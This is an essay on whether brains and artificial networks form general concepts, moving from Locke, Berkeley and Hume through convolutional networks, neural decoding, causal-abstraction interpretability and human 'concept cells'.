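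### General ideas without a general picture

John Locke admitted that his general idea of a triangle, which was somehow of every sort and of none, "cannot exist". George Berkeley mocked this by asking whether two children really couldn't chat about their sugar-plums and rattles until they had tacked together countless inconsistencies. If the idea is a mental picture, Berkeley is right, because a picture of a triangle must have angles of particular sizes.

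Berkeley thought that people reason about triangles in general by letting a particular one stand for the rest. A teacher might draw a triangle with a right angle and two equal sides, and prove that its angles add up to two right angles. The proof holds for every triangle because it doesn't rely on the right angle or the equal sides. But a student has to know which features to ignore. In a later edition of the *Principles of Human Knowledge*, Berkeley allowed that a person can consider a figure merely as triangular, without attending to its particular angles or sides. This is very close to the selective attention that Pasnau finds in Aquinas.

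David Hume added to Berkeley's account a habit of calling up other examples. Suppose the girl hears the word "triangle", pictures an equilateral one, and says that all triangles have equal angles. According to Hume, triangles of other shapes then crowd into her mind and show her that she is wrong. Her readiness to call up these other triangles makes her idea general, so Hume partly anticipated Kenny's view that a concept is an ability. But he couldn't explain how the mind finds the right examples at the right moment, and he attributed this to "a kind of magical faculty in the soul".

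Some figures have too many sides to picture. Feser's example of a thousand-sided figure comes from the *Meditations* (1641) of René Descartes, who wrote that he understood it as well as he understood a triangle, but that his confused image of it would serve equally well for a figure with ten thousand sides. If a regular thousand-sided figure is drawn inside a circle a metre across, the two are never more than about 2.5 thousandths of a millimetre apart. Yet the girl could learn to work out that the figure's angles add up to 179,640 degrees, and that one more side would add another 180. She couldn't get these answers by inspecting a mental picture.

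Hume's reply to cases like this was that people have no adequate idea of a thousand, only a power to produce one by means of the decimal system. This gives up the claim that understanding is picturing but keeps the claim that understanding has a bodily organ. The printed phrase "a thousand-sided figure" is a physical thing that represents such a figure without looking like a polygon or a circle. Descartes's example therefore counts against explaining understanding by mental pictures, not against explaining it by the brain. A physicalist needs a brain process that can group things that look different and distinguish things that look alike.

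### Filters and pooling

In *Empiricism without Magic* (2018), the philosopher Cameron Buckner argues that engineers have already built such a process in deep convolutional networks, layered programs used mainly to recognise what is in a picture. Their main difficulty is that a cat seen from the front may look more like a dog seen from the front than like the same cat seen from behind. Size, position and angle cause this problem for almost every category, and computer scientists call them nuisance variables.

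The networks deal with them by alternating two operations, filtering and pooling. A filter is a small grid of numbers. The network lays it over one patch of the picture, multiplies each number by the brightness beneath it and adds up the results, then does the same for the next patch. The total is high when the patch contains the pattern the filter fits, such as an edge. Pooling keeps only the highest total in each group of neighbouring totals.

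A network can process a row of nine pixels, in which 0 is black and 1 is white, using a filter made of the numbers −1 and 1. The filter subtracts each pixel from the one to its right, so it gives 1 where black changes to white, −1 where white changes to black, and 0 where nothing changes. The network then replaces each −1 with 0. Pooling keeps the highest number in each group of four, and a second round keeps the higher of the two that remain.

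| Row | Pixels | After the filter | After pooling | After pooling again |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edge on the left | 0 0 1 1 1 1 1 1 1 | 0 1 0 0 0 0 0 0 | 1 0 | 1 |
| Edge on the right | 0 0 0 0 0 0 1 1 1 | 0 0 0 0 0 1 0 0 | 0 1 | 1 |
| No edge | 1 1 1 1 1 1 1 1 1 | 0 0 0 0 0 0 0 0 | 0 0 | 0 |

Compared pixel by pixel, the row with an edge on the left differs from the plain white row in two places and from the other row with an edge in four, so it is more like the white row. But in the last column, the two rows with edges match each other and the white row differs from both.

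A real network has many filters, with a new set between successive rounds of pooling. Later filters respond to arrangements of what earlier ones detected, such as edges that meet at a corner, and then corners joined by edges. The order matters because a network that discarded all positions at the start couldn't distinguish a triangle from three loose strokes. During training, a program adjusts the numbers in the filters slightly whenever the network mislabels a picture, to reduce the error, so nobody has to choose them.

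The activity in a layer can be represented as a point in a space with one dimension for each unit. In the later layers, the points for triangles are close together and separate from those for squares. Buckner suggests that Locke's general idea might be something like the region that the triangles occupy. That region includes points for both equilateral and scalene triangles, but it isn't itself a triangle. Nobody could picture it, so Berkeley's failure to do so is no argument against it.

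Engineers have also built networks that work in reverse, turning a point in such a region back into a picture. One network drew chairs from many angles, including new designs halfway between two familiar ones. Buckner thinks this is what Hume was missing, a way to produce suitable examples without magic. Recognising chairs was harder. In a standard test with twenty kinds of object, networks of the time did worst on chairs, with scores between 50 and 70 per cent.

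Pooling removes less information about position than the table suggests. Researchers who analysed networks of this kind in 2016 found that details such as an object's size and position were easiest to recover from the deepest layers. So a network can form a category while keeping what is peculiar to each example, by rearranging the information so that these differences don't interfere with recognising the category.

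Buckner believes that mammals' brains do something similar. In 1962, David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel described cells in the cat's visual cortex that fire at an edge in one position, and others that fire at the same edge across a range of positions. Kunihiko Fukushima copied these two types of cell in an artificial neural network in 1979. Later work confirmed both patterns of firing, but not the wiring that Hubel and Wiesel had inferred from them. Buckner therefore claims only that brains and networks both alternate between steps that detect a pattern and steps that tolerate variation.

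### Whether sorting is enough

The toy box with a triangular hole also sorts shapes, and a critic may say that these networks are only much better toy boxes, with no grasp of what a triangle or a chair is. Adversarial examples give this objection some support. Adding a carefully chosen speckle to a photograph, so faint that people hardly notice it, can make a network confidently mislabel the photograph. Buckner answers that a model of abstraction needn't match people in every detail, especially on pictures that would never occur naturally. That is reasonable for a model of how animals sort things. It is less convincing as a defense of the claim that the network has picked out what makes something a chair, since the speckle has nothing to do with that.

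The training is also open to objection, because the people who labelled the photographs already had the concept of a chair, and their labels determined which likenesses the network would preserve. Edmund Husserl had raised a more general form of this objection against the empiricists. He argued that things are alike only in some respect, so saying that people notice a likeness does not by itself explain how they come to think of that respect.

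But a teacher told the girl which cards were triangles, and nobody thinks this disqualifies her. Labels aren't always necessary, either. AlphaGo Zero, a program from Google DeepMind, started with the rules of Go and learned its strategies entirely by playing against itself. The results of those games determined which positions it came to treat alike.

Buckner sets aside concepts in Frege's sense, which people share and can apply correctly or incorrectly. He also says that networks may need further components to discover mathematical and geometric properties. An argument is logically valid, for example, only if it stays valid under every change of subject matter, and it isn't clear how filters and pooling could check every case.

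According to *Imagination is a Powerful Deceiver* (2025), a commentary on Buckner's later and more ambitious book, *From Deep Learning to Rational Machines*, he now aims to show that suitably arranged networks can explain a wide range of human and animal faculties, and that these networks will fit the proposals of historical empiricists fairly closely. He imagines a mind with separate modules for faculties such as memory, imagination and attention, none built for a particular subject. Aquinas also divided the mind's work among several powers, and Buckner draws on Avicenna, whose list of inner senses Aquinas had used. A critic who thinks an image classifier lacks understanding would now have to argue that the whole arrangement of modules lacks it.

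### Generalising across a hidden context

The members of a visual category usually have something visible in common. In a 2024 *Nature* study, Hristos Courellis and colleagues looked at how the brain represents something that people can't see. As they explain in *The shape of our thoughts*, the participants were 17 hospital patients who had electrodes in their brains to monitor epileptic seizures. On each trial, a patient saw a picture, answered "left" or "right", and could win 5 or 25 cents. The correct answer and the reward depended on which of two contexts was in force, but nothing on the screen showed the context, and it changed without warning.

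Each change of context reversed the correct answer for every picture. A patient who had only memorised the answers would have to relearn them one at a time, but one who had worked out that there were two contexts could detect the change from a single mistake and then get the other pictures right without relearning them.

The team recorded more than 3,000 neurons in six brain areas. When patients could make this inference, activity in the hippocampus, a structure deep in the brain important for memory, represented the context in what the researchers call an abstract format. They didn't see this effect in the other areas.

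Suppose a researcher records two cells in two contexts while showing a picture of a dog or a cup. The first cell fires 2 times a second in one context and 8 times in the other, whichever picture is on the screen. The second cell fires 3 times a second for the dog and 9 times for the cup. If she studies only the dog trials, she can tell the contexts apart by checking whether the first cell fires more than 5 times a second. The cells represent context abstractly in the sense that her rule also works for the cup, although she didn't use the cup trials to find it.

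Now suppose the first cell does the opposite when the cup appears, firing 8 times in the first context and 2 times in the second. The two cells still carry the information, because anyone who checks both can work out the context. But the rule that worked for the dog gives the wrong answer for the cup every time.

A group of cells represents something abstractly, on the geometric definition, if a linear decoder fitted to some conditions succeeds on others. A linear decoder multiplies each cell's firing rate by a fixed number, adds up the results and compares the total with a threshold. Bernardi, Benna and colleagues applied this test to recordings from monkeys in *The Geometry of Abstraction in the Hippocampus and Prefrontal Cortex* (2020). Researchers call the decoder's score on the new conditions cross-condition generalisation performance. They also check whether a change of context shifts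 the activity in the same direction for every picture. In the abstract case of the example, the change raises the first cell's rate by 6 for both pictures. In the other case, it raises the rate by 6 for the dog and lowers it by 6 for the cup.

Benna (2019), in an abstract for the *28th Annual Computational Neuroscience Meeting*, defined abstraction as finding a feature that several examples share. He noted that neurons could represent such a feature by discarding everything else about the examples, but that they could then represent only that feature. The monkeys' neurons represented several at once. This is a problem for Klima's argument that matter can't abstract because it can't discard information about individuals. The two cells in the example keep track of which picture is on the screen, and the signal for the context is the same whichever picture it is. Klima could still reply that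 a signal common to several pictures isn't a thought about a universal.

In the Courellis study, some patients worked out the contexts for themselves and others had the rules explained to them, and the hippocampus showed the same abstract format in both cases. This fits how people usually learn concepts. The girl, for example, learned about triangles partly from cards and partly from being told.

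### Later tests in people, monkeys and language models

Several teams have since applied the same test elsewhere. In *Neural geometry in the human hippocampus enables generalization across spatial position*, Chericoni, Diao and colleagues (2026) recorded 726 hippocampal neurons while 21 people steered a dot around a screen in pursuit of fleeing squares. They trained a decoder to tell from these neurons whether the player's own dot was on the left or the right. The same decoder, unchanged, also gave the correct side for the square the player was chasing 73 per cent of the time, where guessing would give 50. For a square the player was ignoring, it was right only 32 per cent of the time, so the code for that square was roughly the reverse.

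One could describe this as an abstract signal for "left" that applies to oneself and to others, but the game itself may explain part of it. A player tends to be on the same side of the screen as the square she is chasing, and perhaps on the opposite side from the one she is ignoring. The team's models of single neurons account for such correlations, but if some remained, one would still expect the reversal.

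The abstract format also appears outside the hippocampus. In *Learning shapes neural geometry in the primate prefrontal cortex*, Wójcik, Stroud and colleagues (2026) recorded 376 neurons at the front of the brain in two macaques, starting on the day the animals first met a task and sampling new neurons in each session. A blue patch followed by a square led to a reward, as did a green patch followed by a diamond, but the other two pairings did not, so the animals needed both colour and shape to predict the reward. Early on, a decoder could read the colour, the shape and the combination from the neurons. With practice, the signals for colour and shape weakened while the signal for the combination held steady. When the researchers introduced new stimuli, activity in this area came to represent old and new pairings along a shared direction. This looks a good deal like leaving out irrelevant details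 and applying what remains to new cases.

There is evidence from people too. The brain scans in *An abstract relational map emerges in the human medial prefrontal cortex* show a signal for an object's place in a network of relations, and this signal carries over to a second network made of different objects. So the Courellis study may have found no effect outside the hippocampus more because of its task or electrode placement than because of a rule about where the brain abstracts.

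None of these recordings shows that the abstract format helps anyone make the inference, since the format might only accompany it. Zeng and Wang (2026), in *Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models*, could test this directly because they used artificial networks. They turned the hidden-context task into text, with nonsense words such as "baf" and "teq" in place of pictures, and gave it to language models from the Llama and Qwen families. The models inferred the change of context in 16.2 per cent of sessions. This rose to 43.2 per cent after Zeng and Wang trained them only to make the shift between contexts run in the same direction for different conditions, without teaching them to predict the task's text. Ordinary training on examples of the task raised the figure further, to 76.1 per cent, and made the internal format more abstract as a by-product.

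This is good evidence that the format has some effect, at least in language models. It is weaker evidence that a system can find the right distinction by itself, because the geometric training, unlike the ordinary training, relied on the researchers' knowledge of which context was which.

### What a Thomist would say is missing

Much of this machinery corresponds to functions Aquinas assigned to bodily organs, so a Thomist can accept it. A network gets shape from differences in brightness, as the girl's eye gets the shape of the card from the edges of the white. When it labels a photograph as a chair, it does roughly what the cogitative power does in treating an individual as a member of a kind. Producing sample chairs from a category is a little like turning to phantasms for examples.

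The signal for a hidden context is closer to what Aquinas attributed only to the intellect. It is the same across pictures that look nothing alike, and it lets a person act correctly on a picture she hasn't yet seen in the new context. Connections that outlast the activity they support are also a counterpart to the way the intellect keeps its species ready for use.

A Thomist would answer that a signal which carries over from one picture to another isn't an understanding of what the pictures have in common. The girl knows that a figure with one slightly curved side isn't a triangle, however much it looks like one, and she can say why. She also knows that the angles of every flat triangle add up to two right angles, including triangles nobody will ever draw. A decoder that succeeds on new conditions shows only that the signal covers the conditions tested.

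A physicalist can reply that these are further abilities, which require a system to combine its signals, form definitions and draw conclusions from them. Filters and pooling don't provide this, but that doesn't suggest that no physical system could. A Thomist may then say that a system with all these abilities would still not grasp the nature of a triangle. This objection no longer depends on anything the system fails to do, so it has to rest on the arguments that matter can't hold a universal or have a determinate meaning.

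## What would count as finding a concept

A signal that carries over from one picture to another may fall short of a concept, but it is better evidence of one than a cell that fires at a single picture. If a neuroscientist recorded from the girl's brain and announced that he had found her concept of a triangle, five findings would support him, in roughly increasing order of strength:

1. Some activity in her brain differs depending on whether she is thinking of a triangle or a square.
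2. The activity for triangles is the same whether she sees one or hears the word.
3. An observer who has only the recording can tell which shape she is thinking of.
4. Her own brain uses this activity when she thinks about triangles.
5. Changing the activity changes what she says and does in the way the concept predicts.

Differences in brain activity are easy to find. A cell in a student's visual cortex that fires at edges with a certain slant will fire at an equilateral triangle but not at an upright square. It won't fire when her teacher says "triangle", so it responds to how some triangles look rather than to triangles as such.

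Another cell might fire 6 times a second on average when she sees a triangle or hears the word, and 5 times a second otherwise. It responds the same way to pictures and words, but if its rate varies between 0 and 12 from moment to moment, the researcher would need many trials to notice the difference. He could hardly ever tell from a single trial what she was thinking about, so the cell would be useless for decoding.

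Decoding can also fail because the instrument is too coarse. Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein (2017), in *Decoding the Brain*, describe a study that compared brain scans of macaques with recordings from single cells in areas that respond to faces. A decoder could identify which way a face was turned from the scans. It couldn't identify whose face it was from scans of the face areas nearest the front of the brain, although single cells there carry strong signals about identity.

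### Why decoding is weaker than it looks

Many neuroscientists assume that if they can decode something from a pattern of brain activity, they have strong evidence that the pattern represents it. Ritchie and colleagues call this the decoder's dictum and argue that it is false, but recent papers still use it. *Canonical template tracking*, a 2023 methods paper, treats above-chance decoding as informative about the content of brain representations, and *The action effect was not affected by cognitive load*, from 2025, treats more accurate decoding as a sign of a more robust representation.

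The dictum rests on a reasonable idea. A single brain cell combines its inputs much as a linear decoder does, so if the decoder can tell triangles from squares, a cell further along in the brain probably could too.

But a decoder will use any difference that helps. Suppose the girl looks at solid black shapes on a white screen, and the triangles have less area than the squares, so the screen is brighter when it shows a triangle. A decoder could identify the triangles almost perfectly from cells that respond only to brightness, and the researcher might conclude he had found where her brain represents shape. A careful researcher would make the shapes equal in area, but he can't rule out every such difference, and he usually doesn't know which one his decoder is using.

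Something like this seems to happen with movement. Most cells in a visual area called V5 respond to the direction in which things move, whereas fewer than half the cells in V1, the first visual area of the cortex, are sensitive to movement. Yet in one study that Ritchie and colleagues cite, a decoder was right 86 per cent of the time with scans of V1 and only 65 per cent with scans of V5. Ranking the two areas by decoder accuracy would therefore put them in the wrong order. A likely explanation is that responses in V1 have a slight bias that scanners pick up, and responses in V5 don't.

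Even when a decoder is right about what an area responds to, it may be using a different signal from the one researchers assume. V1 has cells that respond to the slant of an edge, and decoders can read the slant from scans of V1. But each point in a typical scan covers a block of tissue more than 2 millimetres across, which should be too coarse to separate the small columns of cells that respond most to different slants. Researchers disagree about whether the decoders detect an uneven mix of columns within each block, a bias in how V1 maps the visual field, or the outer edges of the pictures.

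### Signs that the brain uses a signal

One way to find out whether the brain uses a signal is to look at people's mistakes. In a 2007 study, people sorted shapes into categories in a brain scanner. A decoder could identify the category from activity in early visual areas whether or not the person answered correctly. In the lateral occipital cortex, a later area that responds to objects, it could do so only when the person answered correctly. So although both areas carry information about the category, only the lateral occipital cortex shows signs that people rely on that information.

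Ritchie and colleagues think that even a link with behaviour is not enough to show that the brain uses the information in an area. Activity in V1 can predict whether someone will see a visual illusion, although V1 mainly represents simple features such as edges. An area can carry information that merely correlates with what the brain is using elsewhere. They consider the evidence stronger when the detailed structure of the activity matches the way people behave. For example, a linear decoder draws a boundary between the patterns for two categories, and people respond faster to things whose patterns are further from the boundary, as one would expect if those cases were also easier for the brain to distinguish.

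Only an intervention can show that the brain needs the signal. In 2016, Leor Katz and colleagues had monkeys judge which way a cloud of dots was moving. Cells in part of the parietal cortex, towards the back of the brain, closely tracked the monkeys' decisions. But the monkeys did just as well when the researchers silenced that area with a drug, and much worse when they silenced V5.

### Breaking a microprocessor

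An intervention can mislead too. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) showed this with a chip that engineers already understand, the one that ran early Atari video games. They studied a simulation of the chip as neuroscientists study brains. The simulation gave them the state of all 3,510 transistors at every moment, far more than anyone can record from a brain.

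They disabled the transistors one at a time, by forcing each to stay on, and checked whether the chip could still draw the first frame of Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. Disabling any one of 1,560 transistors stopped all three games. Another 200 each stopped two games, and 186 stopped only one. The rest, nearly half the chip, made no difference to any game.

A neurologist who found that damage in one place abolished one ability and spared two others would think it an important discovery. By that standard, the chip has Donkey Kong transistors, since disabling any one of them stops Donkey Kong but not the other two games. But each of these transistors does some small job, such as part of adding two binary digits, for any program that needs it. Disabling one stops only Donkey Kong if that game needs the job before its first frame and the other two don't. A fourth game might need it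 as well. Most of what makes Donkey Kong different from Pitfall is in the instructions the chip reads from memory, not in the chip.

Recording from the chip was no more reliable. A few transistors switched on at rates that depended strongly on the brightness of the last dot drawn on the screen, but none of those Jonas and Kording examined had a direct role in setting that brightness. Their switching rates probably varied with the stage the game had reached.

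Jonas and Kording list many differences between a brain and a microprocessor. For example, the chip has only one type of transistor, and people designed it. They also admit that their experiment would have been more informative if they could have controlled which operation the chip was carrying out when they disabled a transistor. Seeing whether a game starts is a crude test, because a machine can fail to start for many reasons. To find where a game stores the player's number of lives, it would be better to look for a place where changing a 3 to a 5 gives the player five lives.

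Brain damage that stopped the girl from answering questions about triangles might also have spared the concept. A researcher would have much better evidence of having found it if they could replace the activity for "triangle" with the activity for "square", and she then said that the figure she was thinking of had four sides and angles adding up to 360 degrees.

### Room for error

A pattern in the girl's brain represents dogs only if it can be wrong, for instance when she sees a fox at dusk and takes it for a dog. A map can be wrong in this way, by showing a bridge that isn't there, but smoke can't misrepresent anything, even though it carries information about fire. A recording of her brain shows that the fox set the pattern off, but not whether that was a mistake.

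*Use and usability* (2026) discusses objects that happen to look like faces. Suppose they produce the same activity as real faces in the fusiform face area, a region on the underside of the brain that responds strongly to faces. Calling this a mistake requires a further assumption, such as that the area's task is to detect faces, or that the areas receiving its signals treat the activity as a sign of a face. The researcher therefore has to say what the activity is for, and needs evidence for that as well.

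Not everyone requires that a representation can be wrong. In 2023, the philosopher Jacqueline Harding proposed three criteria for representations in language models: they carry information, the system uses that information, and they can misrepresent. *Representation in large language models* (2025) largely accepts the first two but omits the third, on the grounds that calling something a misrepresentation doesn't explain anything by itself.

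Scientists seem reluctant to speak of error at all. Favela and Machery (2023), in *Investigating the concept of representation in the neural and psychological sciences*, surveyed 736 researchers and analysed the answers of 177 neuroscientists, 159 psychologists and 184 philosophers. Each participant read four short descriptions of experiments in which part of a brain responded to pictures of things like faces and houses. They then rated, from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree", the claims that the activity represented the pictures, was about them, identified them, carried information about them, processed them or responded to them.

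A large majority in each field said that cognition involves representations. But when neuroscientists and psychologists had to say whether specific brain activity was a representation, their average answer was close to "neither agree nor disagree". Most individual answers were also near the middle, so the average didn't come from two opposing camps. They were more willing to say that the activity responded to the pictures, processed them or carried information about them.

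It made little difference to the neuroscientists and psychologists in Favela and Machery's experiments whether the activity was in a single cell or a whole area. They were also no more willing to speak of representation when they learned that the area belonged to a larger network for recognising faces. Psychologists were more willing if the area responded only to faces rather than to both faces and houses, but there was no clear effect of this kind among neuroscientists. In the last experiment, an area that normally responded to faces responded once to a house, and both groups tended to deny that it had misrepresented the house.

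Favela and Machery suspect that the concept of representation is too imprecise for how scientists use it, and that scientists may need to reform or abandon it. Richmond (2023), in a commentary also called *Investigating the concept of representation in the neural and psychological sciences*, replies that this conclusion depends on an implausible assumption about scientific concepts. The answers may also reflect sensible caution. A doctor who knows what measles is may still decline to diagnose a patient from a two-line description. According to *Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience* (2024), few studies provide evidence for everything that representation involves, and a strong case requires a combination of studies. But caution doesn't explain why the answers depended so little on whether the brain area had a function in a larger network.

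### Swapping states between inputs

*Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) uses the idea of a specific intervention to define when a simple algorithm faithfully describes a complicated artificial network. A researcher guesses the steps the network goes through and matches each one to a part of the network. She then runs the network on two inputs, copies the state of one part from one run into the other, and checks whether the answer changes as it would in the algorithm.

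The example is a puzzle about two pairs of shapes. The answer is "yes" if both pairs match or neither does, and "no" if only one pair matches. The obvious algorithm checks whether the left pair matches, checks whether the right pair matches, and then compares the results.

A very small network could solve the puzzle by coding each shape as its number of corners: 3 for a triangle, 4 for a square and 5 for a pentagon. Two units compare the left pair. One computes the first number minus the second, the other computes the second minus the first, and each outputs 0 if its result is negative. Both units are therefore at 0 if the shapes match, and one is above 0 if they don't. Two more units do the same for the right pair. The rest of the network answers "yes" if all four units are at 0 or if each pair of units has one above 0.

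| Run | Left pair | Right pair | Left units | Right units | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First input | pentagon, pentagon | triangle, square | 0, 0 | 0, 1 | no |
| Second input | square, pentagon | triangle, triangle | 0, 1 | 0, 0 | no |
| First input, with the right units copied from the second | pentagon, pentagon | triangle, square | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | yes |

The algorithm predicts the "yes". The left pair matches in the first input and the right pair matches in the second, so a run that combines the two results should find that both pairs match. The swap can't have just copied the second input's answer, which was "no". The "yes" also counts against other guesses about the network, such as that the right units only recorded which shape came third. If they did, the swap would have changed nothing, since the third shape is a triangle in both inputs.

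Three shapes and four places give 81 possible inputs, and so 6,561 ways to choose the two inputs for a swap. Geiger and colleagues built a somewhat larger network by hand and checked with a computer that it agreed with the algorithm on every swap. They score networks that agree only some of the time by the proportion of swaps that succeed.

In the small network, the result of comparing the right pair is located in the two right units. But *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that agreement between an algorithm and a network under all the corresponding interventions doesn't by itself settle where the network represents each step. Each step must also have its own set of parts, none of which it shares with other steps.

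Nobody can yet carry out such swaps on the girl's brain. Geiger and colleagues observe that researchers can exactly measure and change every unit of an artificial network, but not of a brain.

### When the mapping does the work

In a network that has learned a task by itself, a step in the algorithm rarely has its own units. The information may be spread over many units, just as a point's distance along a diagonal depends on both its horizontal and vertical positions. Researchers therefore use a mapping, a mathematical rule that describes the network's state in new coordinates. The simplest kind rotates the axes so that the diagonal becomes an axis. They swap the value on that axis and translate the result back into the activity of the original units. A program finds the rotation for which the most swaps succeed.

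The definition doesn't require the mapping to be simple. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under fairly mild assumptions, an arbitrarily complicated mapping can match any algorithm for a task to any network that performs the task. The most important assumptions are that different inputs always leave a layer in different states, and that some state of the layer leads to each possible answer. An unrestricted mapping can then work like an enormous codebook. For each combination of inputs in a swap, it can supply a state that leads to the answer the algorithm predicts.

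They also found such mappings in practice. On a version of the puzzle about pairs, more than 80 per cent of swaps succeeded in a network with random connections, which had learned nothing. They then tested language models on sentences where, for example, Juana and Kristi find a mango, Kristi gives it to someone, and the right next word is "Juana". A complicated mapping matched an algorithm for this task perfectly to models with random connections, and could also match it to small trained models that had never learned the task.

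These results don't show that there is no fact about what a network computes, though they seem to support Ross's argument that every physical process fits many incompatible functions. In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) recall older "triviality arguments", on which nearly any object would count as running nearly any program if every mapping were allowed. But a complicated mapping can solve the puzzle itself, leaving the network only to deliver the answer. Similarly, a long enough codebook could translate a shopping list into *Hamlet*, but the play would be in the codebook and not in the list.

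Testing the mapping on new cases can catch this. When Sutter and colleagues trained a mapping on sentences with one set of names and tested it on sentences with other names, most swaps failed. Geiger, Harding and Icard also think that which mappings to allow is best explored in connection with generalisation and prediction. But the test isn't decisive, because the mappings often worked on new inputs of the kind they had been trained on.

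Another way is to allow only simple mappings, such as rotations. On the Juana and Kristi task, these matched the algorithm well only after the network had learned the task, as one would hope. But some networks may store information in more complicated ways, which a researcher who allows only rotations would miss.

Simple mappings can also go wrong. Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, imagine adding a unit to a language model that is at −1 when a sentence is about a man and +1 when it is about a woman. The unit has no outgoing connections, so it can't affect what the model writes. Suppose the model also has a signal that makes it write "is" at −0.5 and "are" at +0.5, and a researcher chooses a mapping that tracks the sum of the unit and the signal. For a sentence about one man the sum is −1.5, and for a sentence about one woman it is 0.5. Copying the woman's sum into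 the man's sentence raises it by 2, and translating the new sum back into the model divides this increase equally between the unit and the signal. The signal rises from −0.5 to +0.5, so the model writes "the man are".

The researcher might conclude that the model uses gender to choose between "is" and "are", when only the mapping links gender to verb choice. Sutter, Yao and colleagues found similar false features in real language models, in grammatical agreement and two-digit addition. A researcher who finds that a swap works still has to check whether the model connects the two signals when nobody is intervening on it.

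## Neurons that respond to one person or place

Researchers can sometimes record from single cells in a person's brain while the person looks at pictures or remembers something. Some of these cells fire at photographs of one film star and at almost nothing else. Neuroscientists call them concept cells. Whether the name is right depends on what makes the cells fire and on whether anyone can have a concept of a single person.

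### From a joke to a recording

In 1967, the Polish neurophysiologist Jerzy Konorski pointed out that Hubel and Wiesel had found cells that respond to edges, whereas people notice faces, animals and objects. He suggested that the brain keeps combining simple responses into more complex ones until it reaches cells that each respond to one familiar thing. He called these gnostic units, from the Greek word for knowledge. At about the same time, Jerome Lettvin, whose team had recorded from frogs' eyes, told his students about an imaginary Russian neurosurgeon who erased a patient's concept of his mother by removing the several thousand cells that represented her, and then moved on to grandmothers. The term "grandmother cell" comes from this joke. *How Human Single-Neuron Recordings Can Help Us Understand Cognition* explains that both ideas were hard to test until researchers found very selective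 cells in the medial temporal lobe, a part of the brain that includes the hippocampus.

Researchers found these neurons in people with epilepsy that drugs can't control. To see where the seizures start, surgeons may leave electrodes in a patient's brain for a week or more, and fine wires at the tips also pick up the firing of nearby cells. In *Invariant visual representation by single neurons in the human brain*, Quian Quiroga, Reddy and colleagues (2005) recorded from eight of these patients. They first showed each patient about 94 pictures of famous people, buildings, animals and objects. They quickly worked out which pictures had set off a response, then showed the patient three to eight different pictures of each of those people or things.

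The wires picked up signals from 993 "units". Of these, 343 were single cells, and the other 650 were small groups of cells whose signals the researchers couldn't separate. Only 132 units responded to at least one picture, and on average these responded to fewer than 3 per cent of the pictures. Fifty-one of the 132 responded to different pictures of the same thing: 38 to a person, 6 to a building, 5 to an animal and 2 to a food. Eight of the 132 responded to pictures of a person or thing and to the matching written name, but to no other name.

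The best-known cell was in one patient's left hippocampus. It fired in response to all seven photographs of the actress Jennifer Aniston by herself, but barely responded to the other 80 pictures. It did not respond to photographs of her with the actor Brad Pitt. A cell in another patient responded to photographs of the actress Halle Berry, a drawing of her and her written name. It also responded to pictures of her dressed as Catwoman, but not to pictures of anyone else in that costume.

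One unit responded to the Sydney Opera House, to the words "Sydney Opera", and to the Baha'i Temple, which the patient had mistaken for the opera house. The unit's firing therefore matched what the patient thought the building was. Many philosophers expect a representation to be capable of error, and the response to the temple looks like such an error, although the unit may also have responded to whatever visual likeness misled the patient.

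### Why they are not grandmother cells

In the strict sense, a grandmother cell is the only cell that responds to someone's grandmother, and it responds to nothing else. The Aniston cell almost certainly fails the first condition. The medial temporal lobes contain about a billion neurons, and the team recorded about a thousand units. If only one cell in each patient had responded to Aniston, the whole study would have had roughly a one-in-a-million chance of finding one. (Lettvin's surgeon had to remove thousands of cells, so even the joke was not about grandmother cells in this sense.)

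The cell fails the second condition too, since it also responded to Lisa Kudrow, Aniston's co-star in the television series *Friends*. Eight of the 51 units that responded across different pictures did so for two people or things. Even if a cell responded only to Aniston throughout an experiment, it might still respond to something the patient wasn't shown. Quian Quiroga and colleagues add that if each cell responded to only one thing, they could hardly have found pictures that triggered responses in so many cells in half an hour.

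Waydo, Kraskov and colleagues (2006), in *Sparse Representation in the Human Medial Temporal Lobe*, turned this reasoning into an estimate. They wanted to know what fraction of all the things a person recognises would make a typical cell fire. They began by treating every fraction from 0 to 1 as equally likely, then calculated how well each would explain the responses of 1,425 units in 34 recording sessions. Their best estimate was 0.54 per cent. They combined this with the figure of a billion neurons and with an earlier estimate that an adult recognises between 10,000 and 30,000 things:

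0.0054 × 1,000,000,000 neurons = about 5 million neurons for each thing

0.0054 × 10,000 to 30,000 things = about 50 to 150 things for each neuron

The estimate assumes that all the cells respond to the same fraction of things, which seems doubtful. An average session had 42 units and 88 pictures. If each unit has a 0.54 per cent chance of responding to any given picture, its chance of responding to none of them is 0.9946 to the power of 88, or about 62 per cent. The other 38 per cent, about 16 units, should respond to at least one. Only about 8 did, although the number of pictures that set off a response was close to the prediction. Some cells probably respond to many things and others to very few.

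Waydo and colleagues consider their figure an upper limit, because the wires miss silent cells and because the pictures showed things the patients knew well. But the figure rises to 1.2 per cent if a weaker burst of firing counts as a response. They also admit the cells might signal that something is familiar or recent, in which case each might respond to only a few of the hundreds of things a person is keeping track of.

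If the estimate is roughly right, the medial temporal lobe uses a sparse distributed code, in which each thing activates a small fraction of the cells. The "Jennifer Aniston cell" would then be one of millions that respond to her, and she would be one of perhaps a hundred things that activate it.

### Cells that link one thing with another

The people and things that a single cell responds to are usually related. In *Long-term coding of personal and universal associations underlying the memory web*, De Falco, Ison and colleagues (2016) studied 261 units from 49 patients, each of which responded to more than one picture. They measured how closely two people or things were linked by counting how often web pages mentioned them together. Pairs that activated the same unit had higher scores than other pairs, even among pairs from the same category, such as actors. Visual likeness didn't account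 for the difference. One cell responded to three of a patient's relatives and to two celebrities whom the patient associated with one of them.

Most links, however, do not show up in any given cell. A unit that responded to one thing had only about a 4 per cent chance of responding to another closely linked to it, and about a 1 per cent chance if the link was weak. Neighbouring cells generally responded to unrelated things, so there is no Aniston region that a brain scan, which averages over blocks of tissue, could detect.

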